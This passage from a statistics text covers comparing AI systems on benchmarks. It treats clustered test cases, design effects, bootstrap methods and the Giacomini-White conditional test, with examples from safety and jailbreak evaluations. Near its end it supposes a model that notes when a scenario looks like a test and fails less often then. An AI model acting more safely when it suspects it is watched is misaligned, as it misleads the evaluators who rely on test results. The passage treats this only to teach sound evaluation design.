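The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how alike the cases in a cluster are. It is the share of the variance that lies between clusters:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between clusters and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. At $\rho=0$ a shared source makes no difference, and at $\rho=1$ every case in a cluster has the same loss.

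Take $n$ cases in clusters of $m$, and let each loss have variance $\sigma^2$. The total loss of one cluster has a variance made up of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each, which add up to $m\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]$. Adding the clusters together and dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. If the clusters differ in size, their average size is a reasonable substitute for $m$, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

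With 10 variants of each of 10 templates and an intraclass correlation of 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.66. The standard deviation of the average score is √7.66, or 2.77, times what it would be with 100 unrelated cases. The 100 cases therefore give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Writing more variants would hardly help, because 10 templates can never give more information than 10/0.74, or 13.5, unrelated cases.

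| Arrangement of 100 cases | Worth at ρ = 0.04 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sources, 2 cases each | 96 | 77 | 57 |
| 20 sources, 5 cases each | 86 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 sources, 10 cases each | 74 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 sources, 25 cases each | 51 | 12 | 5 |

Some benchmarks are near the bottom right of this table. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of recommendations for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The intraclass correlation was between 0.87 and 0.91 for all 30 models tested, so its roughly 5,200 questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that answers 75% correctly, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

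The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs, where each case is a cluster of answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times. Because the answers barely varied between runs, treating the 6,750 results as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeated judgments by a language model raise the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

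### How much precision real benchmarks lose

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss directly on GSM-Symbolic, which has 250 templates based on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. A small mathematics model answered 20 variants of each template 64 times. Qiu then drew 1,000 evaluations for each of four arrangements that differed only in the number of templates. Every evaluation had 100 problems, 16 answers per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels.

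| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so it did not show that the last arrangement was much less precise than the first.

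Evaluators would like to know the loss before they run the evaluation. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from 15 of the original questions and used it to try to predict the results on the other 85. The estimate was 0.74, so according to the design effect, the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 2.77 between the first row and the last. It grew by a factor of 3.52 on the 85 held-out questions.

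The formula failed because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. At one difficulty level, the 100 × 1 arrangement used 30 of the 40 available templates. Different draws therefore shared most of their templates and gave unusually similar scores. A *finite-population correction* multiplies the variance between templates by the share left out, here 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. With this correction applied at every level, the predicted factor was 3.49, which was almost exactly right. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and individual predictions had errors from −13% to +16%.

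The correction is appropriate for claims about this pool of templates, but 2.77 is better for claims about templates that nobody has written yet. It is also the right factor for widening an ordinary interval, which already assumes an unlimited supply. At 10 × 10, multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2.

On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories, the effect was much smaller. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems to simulate evaluations of 40 tasks. The intraclass correlation was typically about 0.034, but taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were only as informative as about 26 chosen at random. Results from 10 randomly chosen systems predicted the typical increase for the other 119 to within 3%, provided the tasks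 came from at least two repositories. Three earlier systems were nearly enough for this accuracy. The prediction is less reliable for an individual system, because the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems.

#### A good fit does not prove shared sources

Qiu also applied the formula to MATH-500, whose problems have no source labels. Each simulated evaluation took all the problems from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the actual factor was 2.87. Widening the intervals accordingly raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

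The extra variation came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels. When every evaluation had the same mix, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason, so a good fit is not strong evidence that problems in the same combination share something. To measure the effect of shared sources, evaluators should first hold the mix of subjects and difficulty constant, then estimate the correlation for the groups that still vary.

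### Clustered standard errors

Once the results are in, evaluators can allow for clusters without estimating $\rho$. Miller brought *clustered standard errors*, a standard tool in the social sciences, to language-model evaluation in 2024. For a paired comparison, let $d_{ic}$ be the loss differential on case $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar d$ the overall average. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

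The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If the deviations in a cluster mostly have the same sign, the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller compared the two standard errors for single scores of Anthropic's models. The last column here gives the correlation that the design effect implies for clusters of average size:

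| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

In the earlier example of 120 safety scenarios, there are eight that only A fails and two that only B fails. A's failure rate is 5 points higher, with an ordinary standard error of 2.6 points. The scenarios might be 10 variants of each of 12 templates. If the ten scenarios on which the systems differ come from ten different templates, the clustered standard error is 2.2 points. If the eight that only A fails come from one template and the two that only B fails come from another, it is 6.7 points, and the evidence against A largely disappears.

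Cases can often be clustered at more than one level, such as by template or by the broader attack type. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that clusters that are too small lead to too many false positives, and that adding more data from the same large clusters makes this worse. Clusters that are too large reduce power and can also cause false positives, because there are fewer of them. One cautious rule is to use the level that gives the largest standard error.

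Safety test cases can also be clustered in two ways at once. If evaluators combine 12 jailbreak templates with 10 harmful requests, two cases may share a template or a request. To calculate the variance, evaluators add the sum for template clusters to the sum for request clusters, then subtract the part counted twice. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that the theory for two-way clustering is less settled than for one-way clustering.

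### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors rely on having many clusters, not just many cases, and tend to be too small when there are few clusters. For equal clusters, the formula above gives on average $(G-1)/G$ of the true variance, where $G$ is the number of clusters, so with ten clusters it is 10% too low. This bias is easy to correct, and most software does so. It is harder to remove in regressions with clusters of different kinds. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) proves that the bias in these regressions shrinks in proportion to $1/G$ and derives a correction that leaves a bias of order $1/G^2$.

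Even an unbiased estimate is noisy when it comes from a few clusters. The usual remedy is to take critical values from a t-distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. The 5% critical value is 2.26 for ten clusters, 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two, instead of 1.96. In the example where ten different templates each have one discordant case, the corrected standard error is 2.3 points, so the difference is 2.17 standard errors, just short of the 2.20 required with 12 clusters.

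MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using the *wild cluster bootstrap* routinely as well. For a paired comparison it works as follows:

1. Divide the average loss differential by its clustered standard error.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin. On tails, reverse the sign of every loss differential in that cluster.
3. Calculate the same ratio for the altered data, and repeat many times.
4. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a ratio at least as far from zero as the original.

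Reversing the signs of whole clusters preserves the dependence within them and simulates the case where there is no average difference. With five clusters there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. Pesaran and Xie report that the bootstrap works better with six possible multipliers than with two when there are 12 or fewer clusters. But if all the discordant cases come from two templates, the evaluation has only two informative clusters, and no choice of multipliers can make up for the missing evidence.

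The *cluster jackknife* leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the result changes. It gives another standard error, which is often more reliable with few clusters, and shows when the result depends heavily on a single source. If eight of A's failures come from one template, leaving out that template turns B's 5-point lead into a 1.8-point lead for A. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) introduced newer versions of the wild bootstrap that build on the jackknife.

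The worst failures in this literature occur when only two or three clusters receive a treatment. Pesaran and Xie find that their corrected variance can be negative in such data. A paired comparison avoids this problem because it tests both systems on every template. Testing A on three templates and B on thirty others does not avoid it.

Bowyer and colleagues tried a Bayesian alternative for a single system's score. Their model gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate, and estimates both the overall rate and how much clusters vary. In small sets, the model's intervals had the right coverage, while ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not. As in their other simulations, they drew the data from the distributions the model assumes, which favours the model.

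When a set has only one or two sources, the correlation between cases from the same source has to be estimated from other data. With all 40 SWE-bench tasks from one repository, resampling repositories gave intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. Qiu instead widened the ordinary interval using a correlation estimated from earlier systems, and coverage was about 94 to 95%. On GSM-Symbolic, the same method gave 93 to 98% coverage for the average share of correct answers. It did not work for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Red teaming may have the same problem, because it often counts an attack as successful if any attempt works.

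### The correlation of the loss differential

When comparing two systems, the relevant $\rho$ is that of the loss differential, which can be very different from that of either system's losses. If both systems fail every variant of the same templates and pass every variant of the others, each system's losses have a correlation of 1 within templates, but every differential is zero, so pairing removes the clustering. Clustering remains when a template exposes a weakness in only one system, as a particular jailbreak might.

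Kotawala estimated this correlation on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, for neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on a leaderboard. The median was 0.001, which still gives a design effect of 1.88 because each subject has about 859 questions. The fourth and fifth models had a correlation of 0.036, because much of the gap between them came from certain subjects. Accounting for the correlation raised the number of questions needed to detect that gap with 80% power from 432 to 13,621. It also raised the number of neighbouring pairs for which the test was too small from four to six out of nine.

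Subjects should count as clusters if the claim is about subjects in general and these 14 are a sample of them. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects, differences between them are part of what the evaluation measures. Kotawala tried other groupings and found five to nine unresolved pairs, depending on the grouping. Grouping questions by difficulty left nine unresolved, which raises the same doubt as the MATH-500 result.

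A statistical model can miss this correlation even if it includes clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a model with a random effect for each cluster and each question. With only the cluster effect, the standard error of a difference on MMLU-Pro was 1.57 points, because the model did not account for the pairing of questions. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the ordinary paired value of 1.28. But both effects are the same for every system, so they cancel when one system's score is subtracted from another's. The model therefore treats the loss differentials within a cluster as independent. To allow for clusters on which one system does unusually well, it would also need a random effect for each combination of system and cluster.

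Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Suppose a system passes all 300 prompts in a test made from 30 templates with 10 variants each. If the prompts were independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.0%. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, this model gives an upper limit of about 3.4%. Dividing 300 by the design effect of 5.5 and putting the result into the exact formula is simpler, but gives 5.3%. Kaur advises against this shortcut because the design effect describes a variance, not a number of independent trials.

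The correlations measured here come mostly from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Safety evaluators should estimate their own, ideally from the loss differentials between two earlier systems similar to the ones they want to compare.

### Dividing a budget

Evaluators can spend money on new sources, on more variants of each source, or on more runs of each variant. With $G$ sources, $m$ variants per source and $K$ runs per variant, the variance of the average loss differential is

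$$\frac1G\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{mK}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$, $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the variances between sources, between variants of a source and between runs of a variant. New sources reduce all three terms, variants reduce two and runs only the last. If a source costs $c_s$, a variant $c_v$ and a run of both systems $c_r$, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

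$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_s\,\sigma_v^2}{c_v\,\sigma_b^2}},\qquad K=\sqrt{\frac{c_v\,\sigma_a^2}{c_r\,\sigma_v^2}}.$$

Suppose a physician charges $200 to write a scenario and $5 to check a variant, and each run of both systems costs $1. Let the three variances be 0.02, 0.01 and 0.07. The formulas give about four variants per scenario and six runs of each. A budget of $12,000 could buy any of the following:

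| Scenarios | Variants of each | Runs of each variant | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 51 | 1 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 4 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 90 | 6 | 4.5 |

The last row has by far the most results, 5,400 for each system, but also the largest standard error. Repeating the runs gives most of the possible improvement here because the answers vary a lot from run to run. It would help much less with systems that answer consistently.

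Evaluators should spread cases over as many sources as possible when new sources are no harder to add than variants, for example when choosing a subset of an existing benchmark. They should still keep the mix of subjects and difficulty fixed. On SWE-bench, choosing repositories with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points because it changed which tasks were likely to be included.

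A pilot study to estimate the variances needs several variants from each source to separate the first two terms. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. All variants of a question, including those at other difficulty levels, must go together into either the pilot data or the test data. The pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one full evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if evaluators reused its estimates many times. Developers who test successive versions of a model on the same benchmark can use their earlier results instead, without extra model calls.

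## Testing whether the better system depends on a known context

The tests so far ask which system has the lower average loss. An average difference of zero can mean that two systems perform alike, or that each does better in some contexts and the differences cancel out. Suppose two systems face 100 single-turn cases, where a user asks one question, and 100 agent cases, where the system carries out a task with tools:

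| Context | Only A fails | Only B fails | Average loss differential (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single-turn cases | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 100 agent cases | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| All 200 cases | 12 | 12 | 0 |

A paired test on all 200 cases shows no sign of a difference. But A looks safer for questions and B for agent tasks. The kind of request is a *context variable*, a property of a case that an operator knows before either system responds.

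### Equal on average or equal in every context

Let $d_i$ be the loss differential on case $i$, and let $\mathcal F_i$ stand for everything known before the systems respond. The two hypotheses are

$$\mathrm E[d_i]=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm E[d_i\mid\mathcal F_i]=0.$$

The first hypothesis is equal average loss, the null hypothesis of the Diebold-Mariano test. The second is *equal conditional predictive ability*, which means that nothing known beforehand predicts which system will have the lower loss. The second is stronger because an expected differential that is zero whatever is known must also be zero on average, while the example shows that a differential can be zero on average and still be predictable.

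In the published version of their article (2006), Giacomini and White present the average comparison as a special case of the conditional one. They consider both informative, but argue that a forecaster choosing a method for next month should use what is known about current conditions.

### The test step by step

An analyst can't test everything in $\mathcal F_i$ at once, so they choose a few context variables and put them in a *test function* $h_i$, a list of $q$ numbers for each case. In the example, $h_i$ can be (1, 0) for a single-turn case and (0, 1) for an agent case.

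Under the null hypothesis, multiplying the differential by anything known beforehand still gives an expected value of zero:

$$\mathrm E[h_i d_i]=\mathrm E\big[h_i\,\mathrm E[d_i\mid\mathcal F_i]\big]=0.$$

The first step works because $h_i$ is a fixed quantity once $\mathcal F_i$ is known, so it can move outside the inner expectation. The null hypothesis then sets the inner expectation to zero. Giacomini and White test this *moment condition*. Writing $Z_i=h_id_i$ and $\bar Z$ for its average over $n$ cases, they calculate

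$$T=n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,\qquad \hat\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Z_iZ_i'.$$

This *Wald statistic* measures how far the $q$ averages are from zero, relative to their noise and allowing for correlation between them. If the null hypothesis is true, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom in large samples. The 5% critical value is 3.84 for one variable, 5.99 for two and 11.07 for five.

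The formula for $\hat\Omega$ contains no autocovariances, even for forecasts in time order. The known information includes past differentials, so under the null hypothesis they cannot predict the next one, and there is no serial dependence to correct for. Omitting the autocovariances makes the test easy to compute, but it is not justified if the null hypothesis is false.

### The two-context example

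In the example, the averages in $\bar Z$ are −8/200 and +8/200, or −0.04 and +0.04. Each context has 12 discordant cases, so the diagonal entries of $\hat\Omega$ are 12/200, or 0.06. The other entries are zero because no case belongs to both contexts. The statistic is

$$T=200\left(\frac{0.04^2}{0.06}+\frac{0.04^2}{0.06}\right)=5.33+5.33=10.67.$$

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.005.

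Each 5.33 is the ordinary McNemar statistic for one context. In general, if losses are 0 or 1, cases are independent and each case belongs to one context, then

$$T=\sum_c\frac{(a_c-b_c)^2}{a_c+b_c},$$

where $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the numbers of cases in context $c$ that only A fails and that only B fails.

The chi-square approximation is rough with only 12 discordant cases per context, but an exact version is easy to calculate. As in the exact McNemar test, the analyst treats each of the 24 discordant cases as a fair coin toss, here keeping 12 in each context. The probability of a statistic of at least 10.67 is then 0.0037, so the result does not depend on the approximation.

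#### What a significant result means

The statistic squares the differences, so their direction disappears. Three quite different patterns, each with 12 discordant cases per context, give similar results:

| Pattern | Single-turn: only A, only B fails | Agent: only A, only B fails | p-value, average test | Joint statistic | p-value, joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system better in one context | 2, 10 | 10, 2 | 1 | 10.67 | 0.005 |
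| B better in both | 10, 2 | 10, 2 | 0.001 | 10.67 | 0.005 |
| Difference only in agent cases | 6, 6 | 11, 1 | 0.04 | 8.33 | 0.016 |

A significant joint test therefore shows only that the systems differ in at least one context, not that the better system depends on the context. The analyst can distinguish the first two patterns by testing whether the differential is the same in both contexts. The two differentials are 16 points apart in the first row, with a standard error of 4.8 points, and identical in the second.

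The joint result also does not establish that A wins on single-turn cases or that B wins on agent cases. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.039 for each context alone, or 0.077 after a Bonferroni correction for two tests. The joint test is more convincing because it combines the evidence from both contexts, so its result cannot be attributed to either context alone.

Evaluators can avoid the Bonferroni correction if they fix the order of the tests in advance. They run the joint test first and test each context at the 0.05 threshold only if the joint result is significant. With two contexts, this keeps the risk of any false finding at 5%. If neither context has a real difference, the joint test usually ends the analysis. If one context has a real difference, only the other can produce a false finding. With three or more contexts, evaluators would also have to test combinations of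 contexts. Under this plan, a p-value of 0.039 would be low enough for both contexts. Evaluators who adopt the plan only after seeing 0.077 cannot claim the same protection against false findings.

The joint result can also weaken when cases share a source. Suppose the ten agent cases that only A fails are variants of one template, while the two that only B fails come from two other templates. Clustered standard errors add up the differences between A and B within each template before squaring, which reduces the agent cases' contribution to the joint statistic from 5.33 to 64/102, or 0.63. Even if all the single-turn cases are unrelated, that statistic falls to 5.96 and the p-value rises to 0.051.

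### Two regression shortcuts

Giacomini and White show that ordinary regression software can compute the test. In the first method, the analyst regresses a column of ones on the products $h_id_i$, without an intercept. $T$ is exactly the number of cases times the *uncentred* $R^2$, the share of the sum of squares that the regression explains.

The second method regresses $d_i$ on $h_i$ and again multiplies the uncentred $R^2$ by the number of cases. Its coefficients are easier to interpret, because in the example they are the average differentials in the two contexts. But the method assumes that the differential is equally noisy in every context. The assumption holds there, since both contexts have 12 discordant cases, and both methods give 10.67.

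AI systems may well disagree more often on agent tasks than on simple questions, and then the two methods can give very different answers. Suppose only B fails on six single-turn cases and only A fails on none, while each system alone fails on 25 agent cases. The first method gives a test statistic of 6.0 (p = 0.05). The second gives 1.3 (p = 0.53) because it applies the noise of the agent cases to the single-turn ones as well, so the first method is the safer default.

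### What may enter the test function

A context variable must be known before either system responds. A request's language, its topic and whether the system has access to tools all qualify. Prompt length also qualifies, but splitting prompts into short and long requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off needs its own correction. If the cases have a meaningful order, the test function may also include the results of earlier cases. Difficulty qualifies if people rated it beforehand, but not if "hard" means that A and B often failed.

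The length of a response, the number of tool calls, a refusal and a model's remark that it is being tested are all part of what the system did, so they do not qualify as known context. If evaluators use such remarks to compare the systems separately on cases that a model did and did not recognise as tests, $h_i$ depends on the response. The moment condition then no longer holds, and two equally safe systems can appear to differ.

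Suppose systems A and B both fail on 10% of attempts at every prompt. On a random half of its attempts, A remarks that the scenario looks like a test, and it fails on 2% of those attempts and 18% of the others. Nothing known beforehand predicts which system will do better, so the null hypothesis is true. But if evaluators split 1,000 cases by whether A made the remark, A will look 8 points safer in one half and B 8 points safer in the other. The statistic will be about 40, far above the critical value of 5.99. An operator could not use this difference to choose a system, because the remark appears only after A has started to respond.

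Evaluators can validly study the same question by using a property of the case that does not depend on the responses being compared. They can run each prompt several times beforehand, record how often A makes the remark, and use that frequency as a context variable when comparing fresh runs. They can also ask people to rate how artificial each scenario looks.

### Too few variables and too many

The test can detect only differences related to the variables in the test function. If the evaluators in the example had included only the language of the request, and each language had the same mix of questions and agent tasks, the differences would have cancelled out again. Something may therefore still predict which system is better even when the result is not significant.

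Giacomini and White warn that irrelevant variables reduce the power of the test, so adding every available variable is not a solution. Each irrelevant variable raises the critical value but adds little to the statistic. The next table adds irrelevant yes-or-no variables to the two-context example. The last column gives the number of cases a large evaluation would need for 80% power, relative to a test with only the two contexts.

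| Irrelevant variables | Typical statistic | 5% critical value | Typical p-value | Relative number of cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 5.99 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.07 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 15.5 | 18.31 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 21.6 | 31.41 | 0.36 | 2.2 |

The test in the last row could never be significant, because with losses of 0 or 1, $T$ cannot exceed the number of discordant cases. There are 24 here, and the critical value is 31.41. For the same reason, a test needs at least six discordant cases with two variables, 12 with five and 19 with ten. These minimums only make a significant result possible, and good power requires many more cases.

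Evaluators with a few hundred cases should therefore choose one or two context variables they have reason to expect will matter, before seeing the results. Trying several test functions and reporting the most significant one would bring back the multiple comparisons problem.

### From a test to a choice of system

Giacomini and White also propose a decision rule for use after a significant test. The analyst regresses the past loss differentials on the test function to get coefficients $\hat\delta$. When a new case arrives with context $h$, the predicted differential is $h'\hat\delta$, and the rule is to

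$$\text{use B if } h'\hat\delta>c,\quad\text{and A if } h'\hat\delta<c.$$

The threshold $c$ is zero if only the loss matters. If B is more expensive, and the operator thinks it is worth the extra cost only when it lowers the failure rate by at least 3 percentage points, $c$ is 0.03.

In the two-context example, the predicted differential is −0.08 for questions and +0.08 for agent tasks, so the rule assigns questions to A and agent tasks to B. Used alone, each system has 12 failures that the other avoids. Applying the rule to the same cases leaves only four such failures.

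That improvement is overstated because the same cases were used to choose the rule and to measure its benefit. If the systems were equally good in both contexts, with 12 discordant cases in each, choosing the apparent winner in each context would still appear to avoid, on average, 2.7 of the 12 failures expected on those cases from either system alone. Evaluators should measure the benefit on new cases.

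Giacomini and White applied the test and the rule to monthly forecasts of the US economy from 1972 to 1998. The test function contained a constant and the latest known loss differential. For industrial production one month ahead, they compared two statistical methods. The first used only past values of the series, while the second also used 145 other economic variables but shrank their influence towards zero. With absolute error as the loss, the p-value was 0.001, and the rule chose the second method in every month. The significant result therefore reflected a consistent advantage for the second method, as in the second row of the table of patterns.

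Comparing the first method with a naive forecast of constant growth also gave a significant result (p = 0.02). The rule selected the statistical method in 69% of months and the naive forecast in the rest. The coefficients came from the whole period, so these percentages describe what the rule would have selected with hindsight.

Switching between forecasts based on context is not always worthwhile, even if the context has some predictive value. *Conditional rotation between forecasting models* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2022) derives conditions under which switching improves accuracy. These depend on how accurate the predictors behind the forecasts are and on how strongly the context variables indicate which forecast will be better.

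### Results that arrive late

Forecasts made $\tau > 1$ periods ahead need a different $\hat\Omega$. The latest losses are still unknown when the forecaster makes the next forecast, so the products $h_td_{t+\tau}$ can be correlated up to $\tau-1$ periods apart even if the null hypothesis is true. Giacomini and White add weighted autocovariances up to that lag to $\hat\Omega$ and leave the rest of the test unchanged.

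The same applies to an AI system whose mistakes are discovered only later. If a fraud filter makes one decision a day and the bank learns after five days whether each decision was right, $\tau$ is 5. The test function can include the result of the decision made five days ago, but not yesterday's.

### How the test performs in simulations

In their 2003 draft, Giacomini and White measured the test's size, which is how often it finds a difference when the null hypothesis is true. They made two forecasts from US inflation data, one a moving average and the other a simple regression on the latest value. They then generated artificial outcomes by adding random noise to the average of the two forecasts, so neither forecast was predictably better. The evaluations contained between about 110 and 430 forecasts, and each setting was simulated 10,000 times. At a 10% threshold, the test found a false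 difference in 8.8% to 9.9% of simulations, depending on the setting.

To measure power, they made each loss differential partly predictable from the one before. The test detected this predictability more than half the time once the correlation between neighbouring differentials reached 0.15 to 0.2, again at the 10% threshold. These are good results, but the forecasts and outcomes were continuous, so we can infer little from them about evaluations in which most differentials are zero.

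### Can the null hypothesis be true?

The way Giacomini and White generated their data points to a difficulty. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the null hypothesis is almost never true of real forecasts. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two forecasts of an outcome $y$, with squared error as the loss. The loss differential factors into

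$$(y-f_1)^2-(y-f_2)^2=(f_1-f_2)(f_1+f_2-2y).$$

Both forecasts are known beforehand, so only $y$ is uncertain, and the expected differential is

$$(f_1-f_2)\big(f_1+f_2-2\,\mathrm E[y\mid\mathcal F]\big).$$

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. For example, if two banks forecast inflation of 2% and 4%, expected inflation must be 3% for this to be zero. If they forecast 2.5% and 3% the next month, it must be 2.75%.

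Such a coincidence is especially implausible when forecasters estimate their models from data. In the earlier example with a true mean of 0.2, a forecast of zero and a moving average are equally good overall. But on any given day, they are equally good only if the moving average is 0.4 (or zero, when the forecasts are identical). For the null hypothesis to hold every day, the true mean would have to change with the forecaster's estimation errors.

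Zhu and Timmermann also prove that the null hypothesis is false if both forecasts use only the last $m$ observations and the best possible forecast depends on older ones. The null hypothesis is therefore false under many standard models of economic data, whether or not the forecaster has to estimate any parameters.

Giacomini and White had derived the halfway condition and used it to generate their simulated data, so the dispute is about what follows from it. In the first version of their paper, Zhu and Timmermann concluded that the null hypothesis "cannot be valid" for estimated models and that researchers could not properly use the test to compare them. In their 2022 revision, they wrote that the null hypothesis fails in many situations and advised caution. The revision includes examples in which the null hypothesis holds, such as when one forecast overstates the effect of the latest observation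 by exactly as much as the other understates it.

#### The closest thing to a reply

McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, used constructed data to show that the null hypothesis can hold even when one forecast contains an estimated parameter. The two forecasts are zero and a moving average, and the outcome depends on past values in exactly the way needed for the hypothesis to hold. McCracken called such data strange and very unlikely to occur in economics. The hypothesis also has odd implications for three forecasters. If one bank's forecasts have the same conditional accuracy as a second bank's and as a third's, then the second and third banks must always make identical forecasts.

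A null hypothesis can be useful without being exactly true. Two AI systems are unlikely to have exactly equal average losses either, but testing for equality still helps separate real differences from noise. If the null hypothesis is almost certainly false, though, a significant result is unsurprising, and the test is informative only if it has enough power to detect the differences that matter. McCracken found that the test often lacked that power. In the table, the test function contains a constant and a past loss differential, and the significance threshold is 5%. The data follow a moving average of 175 observations. The null hypothesis is true if the forecaster also averages 175 observations, and false if the forecaster averages 25.

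| Forecasts in the evaluation | False positives, one period ahead | False positives, 12 periods ahead | Power, one period ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 41% | 12% |
| 75 | 8% | 18% | 11% |
| 125 | 7% | 14% | 13% |
| 175 | 7% | 13% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 8% | 67% |

With 25 forecasts, significant results are about as common when the null hypothesis is true as when it is false. The false positives at the longer horizon occur mainly because the long-run variance is hard to estimate. McCracken estimated it with Bartlett weights. A discussant of the paper argued in slides that giving full weight to a fixed number of lags would suit this null hypothesis better, though this can produce the negative variance estimates described earlier.

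Assuming equal noise everywhere, as the second regression shortcut does, is also risky. In the simulations, an estimate that made this assumption had a false-positive rate of 16 to 19% even with 1,000 forecasts. For comparisons of more than two methods, *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods* (Borup and Thyrsgaard, 2017) adds two small-sample corrections to a version of the test.

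#### Using the conditional test for the average

The objection has a more practical consequence for researchers who use the conditional test to compare average losses. If the conditional null hypothesis is false, the loss differentials can be serially dependent, and the simple $\hat\Omega$ is wrong. Zhu and Timmermann simulated forecasts of zero and a ten-observation moving average that were equally accurate on average, and varied how skewed the noise in the outcome was. With a 5% threshold, the tests found a false difference this often:

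| Noise | Forecasts | Simple variance | Diebold-Mariano | Two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly skewed | 200 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Very skewed | 200 | 45% | 38% | 9% |
| Very skewed | 20,000 | 56% | 22% | 6% |

The last method divides the evaluation into two halves and applies a t-test to their averages. It avoids estimating autocovariances, but the critical value for two observations is 12.7, so the test will miss most real differences. Using more blocks would lower the critical value, but each block must still be long compared with the range of the dependence. Skewed losses are common in safety evaluations that score severity.

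For squared-error loss, the halfway condition also suggests an alternative test. If the best forecast is always the average of the two, nothing known beforehand should predict the error of that average. Zhu and Timmermann applied this test and Giacomini and White's to US inflation, comparing a constant forecast with one based on the last four values. When the only variable was the previous error of the average forecast, Giacomini and White's test gave a statistic of 1.45, which is not significant, and the alternative test gave 4.56. Results from the alternative test depended on the variable used. For output growth, it was significant with the previous error (2.27) but not with the difference between the two forecasts (1.22).

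### How far the objection reaches frozen systems

A language model with frozen weights does not re-estimate anything between cases, so it has no estimation errors for the outcomes to follow. With losses of 0 or 1, the halfway condition disappears too. If $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$ are the probabilities that the systems fail given the known information $x$, the null hypothesis is simply

$$r_A(x)=r_B(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

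How plausible this is depends on what $x$ contains. If $x$ contains the full text of the prompt, this requires the two systems to be equally likely to fail on every prompt. Two different models will almost never be, so Zhu and Timmermann's objection still applies, although for a different reason.
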